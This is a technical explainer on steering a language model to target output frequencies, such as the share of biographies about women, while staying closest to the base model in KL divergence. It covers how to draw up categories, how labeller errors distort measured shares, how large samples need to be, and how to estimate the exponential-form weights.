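# Making a language model meet target output frequencies while changing it as little as possible

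## Output frequencies, and what "closest to the base model" means

Rosenfeld (2000) defines a language model as a probability distribution over all possible sentences, and the definition carries over to longer texts. Here $a(x)$ denotes the probability that the model produces the complete text $x$, and these probabilities sum to one over all possible texts. In practice, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), a sampler draws one, and the process repeats until the text ends. The product of the drawn tokens' probabilities is $a(x)$. If the user supplies a prompt, the distribution covers the possible responses to that prompt.

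This distribution covers far too many texts to write out, but we can estimate how often each kind of text occurs by drawing a sample and counting. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) did this in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. They trained it further on Wikipedia biographies and found that about 7.4% of the biographies it then produced were about women. "Biography of a woman" is a *category*, the model before any correction is the *base model*, and 7.4% is the category's *base frequency*. The same biographies also fall into other categories, such as biographies of people in science (1.5%) and people in sport (19.5%).

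The gender skew comes from the training text, which consisted mostly of biographies of men (Elsahar, Dymetman and Khalifa, 2021). Larger and newer models have similar skews. In *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025) asked Gemma-2-9B-IT, a nine-billion-parameter model from Google, for children's stories about a lawyer, and the lawyer was a woman in 18% of them. The *target frequency* is the share somebody wants instead. Khalifa and colleagues chose 50% for the biographies.

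### Conditions on one output and conditions on all of them

A reader can check the condition "every biography must be about a scientist" one biography at a time. Khalifa and colleagues call this a *pointwise constraint*. "Half of the biographies must be about women" is a *distributional constraint*. It is a condition on the share of outputs with some property, so no single biography can meet or break it.

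One notation covers both. Let $\phi(x)$ be 1 if the text $x$ has the property and 0 if it does not. The share of outputs with the property, under a distribution $p$, is then the average of $\phi$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\phi(x)]=\sum_x p(x)\,\phi(x).$$

Setting this average to 0.5 gives the constraint that half the biographies are about women. Setting it to 1 gives a pointwise constraint, since an average of zeros and ones is 1 only if every value is 1. A request can combine the two kinds, such as one for biographies that are all about scientists, with half of them about women.

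The distinction matters because much of the work on controlling language models scores outputs one at a time. Reinforcement learning, in its usual form, gives each output $x$ a score $r(x)$ and adjusts the model to raise the average score, $\sum_x p(x)\,r(x)$. This works for a requirement like "every biography must be about a scientist", but it cannot express "half of the biographies must be about women". If biographies of women score 1 and all others score 0, the model with the highest average score writes only about women. If the scores are reversed, it writes about no women. If every biography scores the same, a model that writes about women 50% of the time does no better than one that does so 7.4% of the time. More elaborate scores do not help, because an average never exceeds its largest entry, so a model that produces only a single top-scoring text does at least as well as any mixture.

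Many training methods also subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model, and with this penalty a mixture can be optimal. The share of women in that mixture depends on the base frequency, the size of the score and the strength of the penalty. It will be 50% only if someone has calculated beforehand which score gives that share.

Elsahar and colleagues make the same criticism of the methods for reducing bias that existed at the time. If a model's texts about some group are too negative, a method that works on one output at a time can force every text to be positive, which replaces one bias with another.

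### Why the target frequency is not enough

A model can meet the target of writing about women exactly 50% of the time and still vary in almost every other way. Half of its output could be one biography of one woman, repeated word for word, with the other half unchanged. Or it could write about women only when the subject is a singer.

This kind of collapse does happen in training. In one comparison, Khalifa and colleagues wanted GPT-2 to produce only texts that a classifier rated "very positive", which is a pointwise constraint. One rival method scored each positive text by the probability GPT-2 gave it and every other text at zero. The model trained this way produced the same sentence, a line thanking readers for supporting journalism, in all 10,000 sampled outputs. Another method penalized moving away from GPT-2, but two sentences still made up about 80% of its sample. The classifier accepted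 these sentences, so the constraint alone did not rule them out.

A second criterion is therefore needed. The usual one is to choose, among all the distributions that meet the target, the one closest to the base model. Although the base model gets the target frequency wrong, staying close to it is meant to preserve the other properties of its output. Open-ended writing has no reference texts to compare with, so, as Khalifa and colleagues note, the pretrained model serves as the standard for fluency. Closeness to it is an imperfect proxy for quality and variety.

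### Measuring the distance

The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a new distribution $p$ and a base model $a$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,a)=\sum_x p(x)\,\log\frac{p(x)}{a(x)}.$$

The KL divergence of the new distribution from the base model is the average, over outputs drawn from the new distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability under the new distribution and its probability under the base model. It is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

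Take the biographies, and raise the share of women from 7.4% to 50% in the plainest way, by making every biography of a woman likelier by the same factor, $0.5/0.074\approx 6.76$. All other biographies must then become less likely, by the factor $0.5/0.926\approx 0.54$. Only two different ratios occur, so the long sum shrinks to two terms:

$$0.5\,\ln 6.76+0.5\,\ln 0.54\;\approx\;0.5\times 1.911-0.5\times 0.616\;\approx\;0.65\ \text{nats}.$$

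Outputs sampled from the new distribution are therefore about 1.9 times as likely, on a geometric average, as they were under the base model. This is the lowest average possible for any distribution in which half the biographies are about women, so this one is the *closest distribution*.

For the model that repeats a single biography, suppose the base model gives that text a probability of $e^{-100}$, a plausible value for about forty tokens. Half of the outputs then have a ratio of $0.5/e^{-100}$, and the divergence is about 49 nats. The table gives the divergence in both orders and adds a model that writes only about women but keeps their biographies in their old proportions.

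| New distribution | Share of women | New distribution first, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,a)$ | Base model first, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(a\,\Vert\,p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both categories rescaled | 50% | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| One biography of a woman, repeated half the time | 50% | 49.3 | infinite |
| Only women, in their old proportions | 100% | 2.60 | infinite |

The order of the two distributions matters because the divergence is an average over the outputs of the first one. When the new distribution comes first, the divergence increases most if the new model produces texts that the base model would hardly ever produce. Putting the base model first makes it increase most when the new model stops producing texts that the base model does produce, and leaving out even one of them makes the divergence infinite.

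Khalifa and colleagues and Smith and colleagues both define the closest distribution as the one with the lowest KL divergence, taking the new distribution as the first argument. One advantage of this order is that it allows pointwise constraints. A model that may write only about scientists must give zero probability to text about anyone else, and with the arguments reversed, its divergence from the base model would be infinite. The drawback is that omitting rare text adds little to the divergence. If a model stopped producing a kind of text that made up 1% of the base model's output, and kept the rest in proportion, the divergence would be only 0.01 nats. A low divergence is therefore good evidence that the model isn't producing gibberish, but only weak evidence that it has kept every rare behaviour.

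(The labels "forward" and "reverse" KL, common in this literature, are best ignored. Khalifa and colleagues call the divergence of their ideal distribution from GPT-2 "forward" and that of their trained model from GPT-2 "reverse", although the new distribution comes first in both.)

Smith and colleagues say they chose this measure from many possible notions of distance because it is tractable for several classes of model. There is also some older evidence that it preserves the right things. In *Adaptive Language Modeling Using Minimum Discriminant Estimation*, Della Pietra, Della Pietra and colleagues (1992) at IBM worked on dictation with n-gram models, which predict each word from the one or two words before it. They adjusted such a model to the words a speaker had used so far in a document, and compared two methods that used the same estimated word frequencies. One method found the model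 closest to the original that had those frequencies, and the other mixed in word sequences counted in the document. On three real documents, the two methods predicted the text about equally well.

Another test compared the two models' perplexity on nonsense strings. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words among which a model is in effect choosing at each step, so a high value means the model gives the text a low probability. After ten sentences of a document, the string "building building building building" had a perplexity of 212 under the mixed model and 2,963 under the one built from the closest distribution. The second model had made "building" more frequent while keeping the original model's low probability for that word following itself. The test used only two invented strings, and the gap on the other was much smaller (417 against 672). Still, the second model behaved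 as one would hope, changing the word's frequency while preserving the grammar.

### From word counts to whole texts

The idea is older than language models. Jaynes (1957), in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, proposed that someone who knows only certain averages should adopt the distribution with the greatest entropy, because it is "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". Kullback (1959) started from an existing distribution and looked for the nearest one that fits the new facts, a method called minimum discrimination information (MDI). Jaynes's rule is the special case in which the starting distribution treats all outcomes alike. The IBM group applied the method to n-gram models and cut the perplexity on one 321-word document from 290 to 208. They could also guarantee that, if the measured word frequencies are accurate, the closest model is nearer to the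 truth than the original was, by at least the divergence between the two models. (The guarantee doesn't cover a 50% target for biographies, which is a preference rather than an estimate of a true frequency.) Kneser and colleagues (1997), in *Language model adaptation using dynamic marginals*, looked for faster ways to do the calculation. Federico (1999), in *Efficient language model adaptation through MDI estimation*, rederived their model and tried it on Italian broadcast news, while Reichl (1999) described constraints on the frequencies of word pairs and triples as well as single words. Work on the method was still continuing in 2020, with *Efficient MDI Adaptation for n-gram Language Models*.

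All of these adjust the probability of the next word, which leaves no natural place for a property of a whole sentence. Rosenfeld, Chen and Zhu (2001), in *Whole-sentence exponential language models*, multiplied a baseline model's probability for an entire sentence by a factor for each of the sentence's features, which is the form needed here. Zhu, Chen and Rosenfeld (1999), in *Linguistic features for whole sentence maximum entropy language models*, found 6,798 features by comparing frequencies in real text with frequencies in text that a three-word model had generated, but the gains in prediction were small. *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* explains that a feature worth one bit per sentence is worth only 0.05 bits per word in a twenty-word sentence, and that training such models required slow sampling methods. Small gains in prediction are no objection when the frequency itself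 is the goal, as it was when the method returned with neural models around the start of 2021. Khalifa and colleagues took GPT-2 as the baseline, though their trained model reached only 36.7% women against a target of 50%. Sampling was still difficult, because they could write down the closest distribution but could not draw texts from it directly.

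## Deciding what to count, what to aim for and how to measure it

Computing the closest distribution requires a list of categories, a procedure that assigns each output to one of them, and a target share for each category. Errors in any of these carry through to the final model. If the procedure mistakes men for women, a model can hit its target exactly by the procedure's count and still write mostly about men.

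### Drawing up the categories

Every possible output must belong to exactly one category. In one experiment, Khalifa and colleagues aimed for 40% of the generated biographies to be about people in art, 40% in science, 10% in business and 10% in sport. These targets add up to 100%, but the four fields made up only a little over 40% of the base model's biographies. Unless some biographies count under two categories, the targets leave no room for politicians, soldiers or anyone else outside the four fields. A fifth category, "other", would have made this omission visible and given those people a target too.

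Some outputs fit no category, or contain too little information to classify. Smith and colleagues had this problem with a model that generates pictures of wild animals. They wanted equal numbers of lions, tigers, wolves, foxes, leopards and cheetahs, but the model that labelled the pictures could also answer "none". It rarely gave that answer for the original pictures, so they set a target of one sixth for each of the first five animals and left the remainder for cheetahs. After training, 8% of the pictures were labelled "none" (some showed cats or dogs) and only 11% were cheetahs. Training also missed some of the other targets, but the constraints set no target for cheetahs alone, only for cheetahs and "none" combined.

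The same issue arises in their children's stories. They scored a story 1 if the lawyer was a woman, −1 if the lawyer was a man and 0 if the gender was unclear, and aimed for an average of 0. That target makes women and men equally common but doesn't fix the share of unclear stories, so a model that never revealed a lawyer's gender would also meet it. Suppose the base model's stories are 18% female, 72% male and 10% unclear. The closest distribution with an average of 0 is then about 44% female, 44% male and 12% unclear. To keep the unclear share at 10%, one has to set separate targets of 45% female, 45% male and 10% unclear.

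Anyone setting targets also has to choose how finely to divide people into categories. Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, use two genders and acknowledge that this oversimplifies. Their five racial categories have no place for someone who belongs to two. The biography prompt in *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models* (2024) offers three genders: female, male and non-binary.

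### Choosing a labeller

The procedure that assigns categories is the *labeller*. The simplest kind is a word list. Khalifa and colleagues counted a text as being about politics if it contained at least one word from a list of political terms. Such a rule takes little computation, and anyone can see why a text got its label. Smith and colleagues used a slightly longer rule for their stories, which they call sufficient for a proof of concept. If the second sentence begins with "he" or "she", the pronoun determines the gender label. Otherwise, the rule searches the first sentence for a title such as "Mrs." or a first name that a software package associates with one gender. If it finds neither, the gender is labelled unclear.

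A rule like this depends on the stories opening in a predictable way. Jiang and colleagues judged keywords inadequate for freer stories about a day in somebody's working life, because the gender is often only implied, so they had another language model (Qwen3-30B) classify each story. A classifier trained for the purpose, such as the one Khalifa and colleagues used to detect "very positive" text, is an option between these two.

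Another option is to make the category explicit in the output. *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models* uses a prompt for a biography with a separate line for gender, so labelling only requires reading that line. The rest of the biography may still contradict that line.

### How labelling errors move the target

Two numbers describe the errors of a labeller that separates stories about women from all others. *Sensitivity* is the share of the stories about women that it labels correctly, and *specificity* is the share of the other stories that it labels correctly. If the true share of women is $\theta$, the share it reports is, on average,

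$$\text{observed}=\text{sensitivity}\times\theta+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\theta).$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the true share:

$$\theta=\frac{\text{observed}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. If a labeller has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90, an observed share of 50% means a true share of $0.40/0.85$, or 47.1%. With the same labeller, a true share of 18% would show up as 25.3%. The labeller overstates shares below two thirds and understates shares above that.

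Good classifiers make errors of this size too. For *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) paid crowd workers to label about 9,000 faces from the image generator StyleGAN2. The workers labelled 64.2% of the faces as women. A classifier with an average accuracy of 97% estimated the share at 61.0%, and another with 86% accuracy estimated it at 53.2%, which would make a skewed generator look almost balanced. Correcting for the classifiers' known error rates changed these estimates to 63.8% and 63.6%. Some improvements reported in earlier papers were smaller than the error of the better classifier.

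The correction needs a hand-labelled sample to estimate sensitivity and specificity, and those estimates add uncertainty. In the example with 0.95 and 0.90, hand-labelling 100 stories of each kind leaves a standard error of about 2.2 points in the corrected share, however many stories the labeller then processes. Reducing it to 1 point takes about 1,000 hand labels in total. Weak labellers need far more, because the correction divides every error by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is close to zero for a labeller that does little better than guessing.

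False positives distort the measured shares of rare categories most. If 1% of outputs belong to a category and the specificity is 0.90, the labeller flags about 11% of outputs, and nine in ten of those flags are wrong. In a small sample, the observed share can also fall below the 10% false-positive rate. The corrected share is then negative and meaningless, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out. Low sensitivity causes undercounting instead. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a language model that checked the work of automated transaction agents caught roughly a fifth of the defect patterns. When a checker this weak reports no defects, the true rate could still be high.

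### Why changing the model can make the errors worse

The figure of 47.1% assumes that the labeller's sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the model changes. Moving to the closest distribution breaks this assumption. Suppose that the 18% of lawyer stories labelled female came from a labeller with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90. (These are invented figures; the rule that Smith and colleagues used may do better or worse.) Then the true share of women is only 9.4%, and 1,000 stories divide as follows:

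| | Labelled female | Labelled other | True share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 180, of which 89 are about women | 820, of which 5 are about women | 9.4% |
| Closest distribution with an observed 50% | 500, of which 248 are about women | 500, of which 3 are about women | 25% |

The closest distribution makes every story labelled female more likely by the same factor, whether or not the label is right. Stories wrongly labelled female therefore become more common along with the correctly labelled ones, and the labeller's specificity falls from 0.90 to 0.66. When 50% of the stories are now labelled female, the true share is only 25%. Even if the model wrote only stories that this labeller labels female, the true share would be just under 50%.

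Lee and colleagues list the assumptions behind several corrections. They prefer the Rogan–Gladen formula because in their setting the true share changes while the labeller's error rates do not. Another correction on their list fits this case better. It uses the fraction of each label's outputs that are truly about women, measured on the base model, and assumes that this fraction stays the same, which rescaling by label guarantees.

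Training can add a different kind of error. A trained model only approximates the closest distribution, and if its training signal comes from the labeller, it may move towards texts that the labeller gets wrong. A model trained using the rule for children's stories could open with "She" and then write about a male lawyer, because the rule doesn't check anything after the second sentence begins. In work by Khalifa and colleagues, a model trained only to satisfy a "very positive" classifier produced a text that began "Featuring the highest quality performance performance performance", and the classifier accepted it. Keeping the trained model close to the base model limits this drift but does not rule it out.

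The safest check is to hand-label a fresh sample after every change to the model, because a grader's error rates can differ from one model to another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), language models graded two other models' answers to biology questions. For one grader, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. Using one set of error rates for both models produced a confident estimate that put the wrong model ahead. Comparing a model before and after training carries the same risk.

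### One target for each prompt, or one for all of them

Suppose users ask for equal numbers of stories about lawyers and nurses, and the model makes 10% of the lawyers and 90% of the nurses women. Women then make up 50% of the lawyers and nurses combined, so the model meets a *pooled constraint* of 50%, but it fails a *per-prompt constraint*, which requires 50% for lawyers and 50% for nurses.

Whether a model meets a pooled constraint also depends on the mix of prompts. If users start asking for three lawyer stories for every nurse story, the pooled share of women drops to 30%, although the model has not changed. A publisher who commissions a fixed set of stories for one book knows the mix and may care only about the total. For a public chatbot, the mix is unknown and each user sees the results of only a few prompts, so per-prompt constraints make more sense. Smith and colleagues chose per-prompt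 constraints for this kind of story, with a separate condition for each profession.

The pooled version is the weaker demand, since any model that gives 50% for every prompt also gives 50% overall. It therefore never requires a larger change to the base model. (The calculation for pooled constraints comes with the methods for meeting several sets of frequencies at once.)

A per-prompt constraint still requires deciding which wordings count as the same prompt. Teo and colleagues asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for a photo of a face, using four neutral phrases with similar meanings. By hand count, the share of women was 18.6% for "an individual", 22.6% for "one person", 26.2% for "a human being" and 54.8% for "a person". A test using only "a person" would have made the generator look close to balanced. It is safer to set the target for a request and measure it over many wordings,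 as Jiang and colleagues did with 100 phrasings for each occupation, and to check that results don't vary too widely between wordings.

### Which frequencies to aim for

In Gemma-2-9B-IT's stories, 18% of lawyers were women. Smith and colleagues measured this skew against the American Bar Association's figure for US attorneys in 2024, which was 41%, but they trained the model towards equal numbers of women and men.

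One reason to aim for 41% is that readers may take what a model writes as evidence about the world. Jiang and colleagues argue that real-world frequencies carry factual information, which matters in applications such as medical diagnosis. Statistics also give a standard that other people can check, and matching them would often be an improvement. Women make up 21% of software developers in the United States, but when Jiang and colleagues asked an untrained model for a software developer's gender, it answered "female" 8% of the time.

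The main objection to real-world targets is that copying today's frequencies helps preserve them. About 96% of US construction and extraction workers are men, so a model with such a target would write children's stories with almost no women on building sites. There is also no single real-world figure. The 41% covers US attorneys of all ages in one year, and a story set in London or among recent law graduates would need a different number.

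Equal shares can be set without data. Jiang and colleagues used only equal targets for race and sentiment because they had no statistics for them. Equal shares also suit educational texts meant to show children that any job is open to them. However, they depend on how the categories are drawn up. Adding a non-binary category lowers the target for women from a half to a third, and with the five racial categories of Jiang and colleagues, Pacific Islanders get the same share as white people. Equal shares can also be wrong when readers treat the outputs as data, as in artificial patient records for a disease that mostly affects one sex.

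Other norms are possible, such as the share of women among new lawyers or among the expected readers. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the choice must depend on the application, and the arguments on each side do apply to different uses. A bedtime story's effect on children matters more than its accuracy about the makeup of the legal profession, since few people read one for that information. For artificial records or simulated survey respondents, accuracy matters more than the effect on readers.

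If we ignore stories with unclear gender, going from 18% women to 41% takes a KL divergence of 0.14 nats, and going to 50% takes 0.26. Both changes are small, so we can't choose between the targets by KL divergence alone. The calculation does need a precise target, however. If a tenth of the stories leave the gender unclear, "41% women" could mean 41% of all stories or 41% of the rest, which is 36.9% of all stories.

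### How many outputs to sample

Even with a perfect labeller, the share of women in a sample differs from the model's true share by chance. If the true share is $p$ and the sample contains $n$ independent outputs, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 100 outputs and a true share of 50%, the standard error of the measured share is 5 percentage points. The average absolute error is about 0.8 times the standard error, so a model whose true share exactly matches the target would still appear to miss it by about 4 points on average.

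Sampling noise affects how we read published results. Jiang and colleagues sampled 100 outputs per occupation and averaged the absolute errors. For equal shares of women and men, the lowest average error in their main results was 4.6 points, over 25 British occupations. A perfect model would average about 4.0 points by chance alone, give or take about 0.6. Their model may therefore be perfect, but it may also have a true error of nearly 3 points in every occupation, which would also produce an average of about 4.6. A slightly different version of their method scored 4.1, and they rightly treat such differences as noise. Their untrained models had errors of 25 to 36 points on the same kind of target, well above the noise.

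Squared errors are easier to correct for noise than absolute errors, because sampling noise adds $p(1-p)/n$ to them on average, which one can estimate from the sample and subtract. Smith and colleagues do this in one of their training objectives. They also took larger samples for evaluation, with 2,048 stories per profession, which gives a standard error of 1.1 percentage points at a true share of 50%.

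A standard error of 1 percentage point requires 2,500 outputs, and a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 1 percentage point requires about 9,600. With per-prompt constraints, every prompt needs a sample of this size. Comparing two models with the same precision takes twice as many outputs from each, because both measurements are noisy.

A standard error of 1 percentage point is of little use for rare categories. If a category's true share is 0.1%, a sample of ten outputs is enough to achieve it, but that sample will almost always contain no examples of the category. A better goal is a standard error of one tenth of the share, which requires a sample large enough to contain roughly 100 examples of the category.

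| True share | Standard error with 100 outputs | Outputs for a standard error of 1 point | Outputs for a standard error of one tenth of the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 points | 2,500 | 100 |
| 18% | 3.8 points | 1,476 | 456 |
| 7.4% | 2.6 points | 685 | 1,252 |
| 1% | 1.0 point | 99 | 9,900 |
| 0.1% | 0.3 points | 10 | 99,900 |

Finding no examples of a category proves little unless the sample is large. A sample of 100 outputs has a 37% chance of missing a category with a true share of 1%. It takes about 3,000 outputs with no examples to conclude with 95% confidence that a category makes up less than 0.1% of the output.

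Larger samples don't reduce the rate of labelling errors. If 1% of outputs truly belong to the category, a labeller with a specificity of 0.99 produces about as many false positives as true positives, whatever the sample size. Checking the flagged outputs by hand removes the false positives, and there are few flagged outputs to check because the category is rare. Finding the examples that the labeller missed is harder because they are scattered among all the unflagged outputs.

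## Computing the closest distribution for one set of categories

If the categories are mutually exclusive, computing the closest distribution takes one division per category. Dividing a category's target frequency by its base frequency gives the factor that multiplies the probability of every output in that category. Overlapping categories and numerical scores need more work, but the answer has a similar form.

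### Exclusive categories

Let $b_k$ be the base frequency of category $k$ and $t_k$ its target frequency. We can split the drawing of a text into two steps, first drawing a category and then drawing a text from that category. For the base model this gives $a(x)=b_k\,a(x\mid k)$, where $k$ is the category of $x$. Any distribution that meets the targets has the form $p(x)=t_k\,p(x\mid k)$. The logarithm of the ratio $p(x)/a(x)$ is then a sum of two logarithms, and the KL divergence splits accordingly:

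$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,a)=\underbrace{\sum_k t_k\log\frac{t_k}{b_k}}_{\text{between categories}}+\underbrace{\sum_k t_k\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid k)\,\|\,a(\cdot\mid k)\big)}_{\text{within categories}}.$$

This is the *chain rule* for KL divergence. The between-category part depends only on the base and target frequencies, so it is the same for every distribution that meets the targets. The within-category part is never negative, and it is zero if the texts inside each category keep the proportions they had under the base model. The closest distribution is therefore

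$$p(x)=\frac{t_k}{b_k}\,a(x).$$

The factor $t_k/b_k$ is the *weight* of the category. For the biographies, the weights are 6.76 for women and 0.54 for everyone else, and the KL divergence of 0.647 nats comes entirely from changing the frequencies of the categories. The chain rule also explains the divergence of 49 nats for the model that repeats one biography of a woman half the time. The new frequencies contribute the same 0.647 nats, and replacing all the biographies of women with a single text contributes the other 48.7.

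With more than two categories, each weight is still the category's target divided by its base frequency. For the lawyer stories (18% female, 72% male and 10% unclear), targets of 45%, 45% and 10% give weights of 2.5, 0.625 and 1. A target of zero gives a weight of zero, which removes the category. If a category's base frequency is zero, no weight can meet a positive target, because zero times any weight is still zero.

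Proportions within each category stay the same. If 5% of the women in the base model's biographies are athletes, so are 5% of the women under the closest distribution. The same is true of every other property of those biographies, including their length, style and any stereotypes in them. Proportions across all categories combined can still change. Suppose about 21% of the men are athletes, which is consistent with 19.5% of all the base model's biographies being about people in sport. Once half of the biographies are about women, the share about people in sport falls to about 13%.

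Philosophers call this formula Jeffrey's rule, after Richard Jeffrey, who proposed it for revising beliefs when new evidence changes the probabilities of several exclusive possibilities without making any of them certain. Ordinary conditioning is the special case in which one category has a target of 100%. *Updating Subjective Probability* (Diaconis and Zabell, 1982) states that the rule is valid whenever the revision does not change the relative probabilities within each category. In its example, three trials each give a 0 or a 1, and the order of the results carries no information, so new probabilities for the number of ones determine the probabilities of all eight sequences.

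Someone adjusting a language model can require the proportions within each category to stay the same, because they want to change only the categories' frequencies. If they were updating beliefs instead, they would have to argue that the evidence doesn't affect those proportions.

Jeffrey's rule and KL minimisation give the same answer for exact targets on exclusive categories, but they don't agree in every setting. *Generalizing Jeffrey Conditionalization* (2013) calls their agreement "simply a fluke", because the natural extension of Jeffrey's rule to lower bounds on probabilities does not always minimise KL divergence. The appeal of preserving proportions within categories therefore does not by itself justify using KL divergence in other settings.

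### Overlapping categories and numerical features

A biography can be about a woman and also about a scientist, and some properties are numbers, such as a text's length or a classifier's score. We describe these with features $\phi_1(x),\dots,\phi_m(x)$, each with a target $t_i$ for its average. The closest distribution then has the *exponential form*

$$p(x)=\frac{a(x)\,e^{\lambda\cdot\phi(x)}}{Z},\qquad \lambda\cdot\phi(x)=\lambda_1\phi_1(x)+\dots+\lambda_m\phi_m(x),$$

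where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. There is one $\lambda_i$ for each feature, and the task is to find the values that meet the targets. If the features are categories, a text in category $i$ gets the factor $e^{\lambda_i}$, and a text in two categories gets both factors. *Updating Probabilities* sets out this version for arbitrary, possibly overlapping, events.

With a single category, the exponential form reduces to the two weights from before. The ratio between them is $6.76/0.54=12.5$, so $\lambda=\ln 12.5=2.53$. Smith and colleagues give the general formula for a base frequency $b$ and a target $t$:

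$$\lambda=\ln\frac{t\,(1-b)}{(1-t)\,b}.$$

This is the logarithm of the target odds divided by the base odds.

The gender score of the lawyer stories is a numerical feature with values 1, −1 and 0 and a target average of 0. The solution is $\lambda=\ln 2$, which doubles the probability of each story about a woman and halves that of each story about a man. Dividing all the results by $Z=0.82$ then gives the earlier shares of 44%, 44% and 12%. The unclear stories have a score of 0, so only this division changes their probability, and it makes them more common.

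No closest distribution exists if the targets contradict each other, such as 30% biographies of women and 40% biographies of women scientists. If the targets are consistent, the main requirement is that the base model can produce the texts they call for. *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems* (Csiszar, 1975) proved that, for bounded features, a closest distribution exists whenever some distribution meets the targets at a finite KL divergence from the starting one. For finite tables, *Copula-like inference for discrete bivariate distributions with rectangular supports* (Kojadinovic and Martini, 2023) shows that the closest distribution gives a positive probability to every outcome that is possible under any distribution meeting the targets at a finite KL divergence. It can therefore make a kind of text very rare, but it removes that kind entirely only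 if the targets require it.

Even if the closest distribution exists, $\lambda$ may not be finite. Smith and colleagues prove that a finite solution exists if the targets lie strictly inside the range of attainable averages. A target of 100% scientists lies on the edge of that range, so raising $\lambda$ brings the share closer to 100%, but no finite value reaches it. The closest distribution is then the base model restricted to biographies of scientists. Khalifa and colleagues cover this case with an extra factor that is zero for every text the constraints rule out. They also show that large enough finite values get arbitrarily close. For example, $\lambda=11.1$ is enough to raise the share of biographies about people in science from the original 1.5% to 99.9%.

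### Why no other distribution is closer

A short calculation shows that the exponential form gives the minimum. Let $c$ be any distribution that meets the targets. Taking logarithms of the exponential form gives

$$\log\frac{p(x)}{a(x)}=\lambda\cdot\phi(x)-\log Z.$$

If we average both sides over texts drawn from $c$, the right-hand side becomes $\lambda\cdot t-\log Z$. Every distribution that meets the targets gives this same number, including $p$ itself, and for $p$ the average of the left-hand side is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,a)$. Under $c$, the average of the left-hand side is also equal to $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(c\,\|\,a)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(c\,\|\,p)$, so

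$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(c\,\|\,a)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(c\,\|\,p)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,a).$$

Csiszar compares this to Pythagoras' theorem, with KL divergence in place of squared distance. Since $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(c\,\|\,p)$ is positive unless $c$ and $p$ are identical, every other distribution that meets the targets is further from the base model, so the closest distribution is unique.

The lawyer stories provide a numerical check. Shares of 45%, 45% and 10% also give an average score of 0, so they can play the part of $c$. Their divergence from the base model is 0.20083 nats. The closest distribution is 0.19845 nats from the base model, and the stricter shares are a further 0.00238 from the closest distribution. Fixing the share of unclear stories as well therefore costs almost nothing. (The identity can fail with infinitely many constraints, and Csiszar constructs an example, but a list of target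 frequencies is finite.)

The Pythagorean identity is also useful for checking a trained model. If the model meets the biography target and its KL divergence from the base model is 1.2 nats, then its divergence from the closest distribution is 1.2 − 0.647, or about 0.55 nats. This calculation requires no samples from the closest distribution, but it is valid only if the model meets the target. A model that falls short could have a divergence from the base model below 0.647 nats, since missing the target allows it to stay closer to the base model.

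Targets can also be added one at a time. Khalifa and colleagues use the identity to show that, after finding the closest distribution for some targets, one can add another by starting from that distribution instead of the base model. The result is the same as long as the second calculation still enforces the old targets.

### Estimating λ from a sample

For exclusive categories, counting the base frequencies in a labelled sample is enough. For overlapping or numerical features, $\lambda$ usually has no formula, and $Z$ sums over far too many texts to compute. Khalifa et al. and Smith et al. both estimate $\lambda$ from a sample $x_1,\dots,x_N$ drawn from the base model.

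Khalifa and colleagues use *self-normalised importance sampling*. For a trial value of $\lambda$, each sampled text gets the weight $w_j=e^{\lambda\cdot\phi(x_j)}$. The weighted average

$$\hat\mu(\lambda)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,\phi(x_j)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

then estimates what the features would average under the exponential form with that $\lambda$. Dividing by the sum of the weights makes it unnecessary to know $Z$. The procedure adjusts $\lambda$ by gradient descent to bring $\hat\mu(\lambda)$ closer to the target, and Khalifa and colleagues stopped it when the squared gap fell below 0.01. This is a loose tolerance for a single frequency, since it allows a gap of almost 10 percentage points. Some of their trained model's shortfall (36.7% women instead of 50%) could therefore come from an imprecise $\lambda$ and not from the training.

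Smith and colleagues choose the $\lambda$ that maximises

$$g(\lambda)=\lambda\cdot t-\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N e^{\lambda\cdot\phi(x_n)}\Big).$$

Mathematicians call this the *dual problem*. It replaces a search over distributions of texts with a search over a few numbers. The function $g$ is concave, so any local maximum is also the global maximum, and standard solvers can find it. The slope of $g$ is $t-\hat\mu(\lambda)$, which is zero at the maximum, so the weighted sample meets the targets exactly there. Both methods therefore search for the same solution, but the dual problem is safer because it needs no arbitrary tolerance. The maximum value of $g$ also estimates the KL divergence of the closest distribution from the base model.

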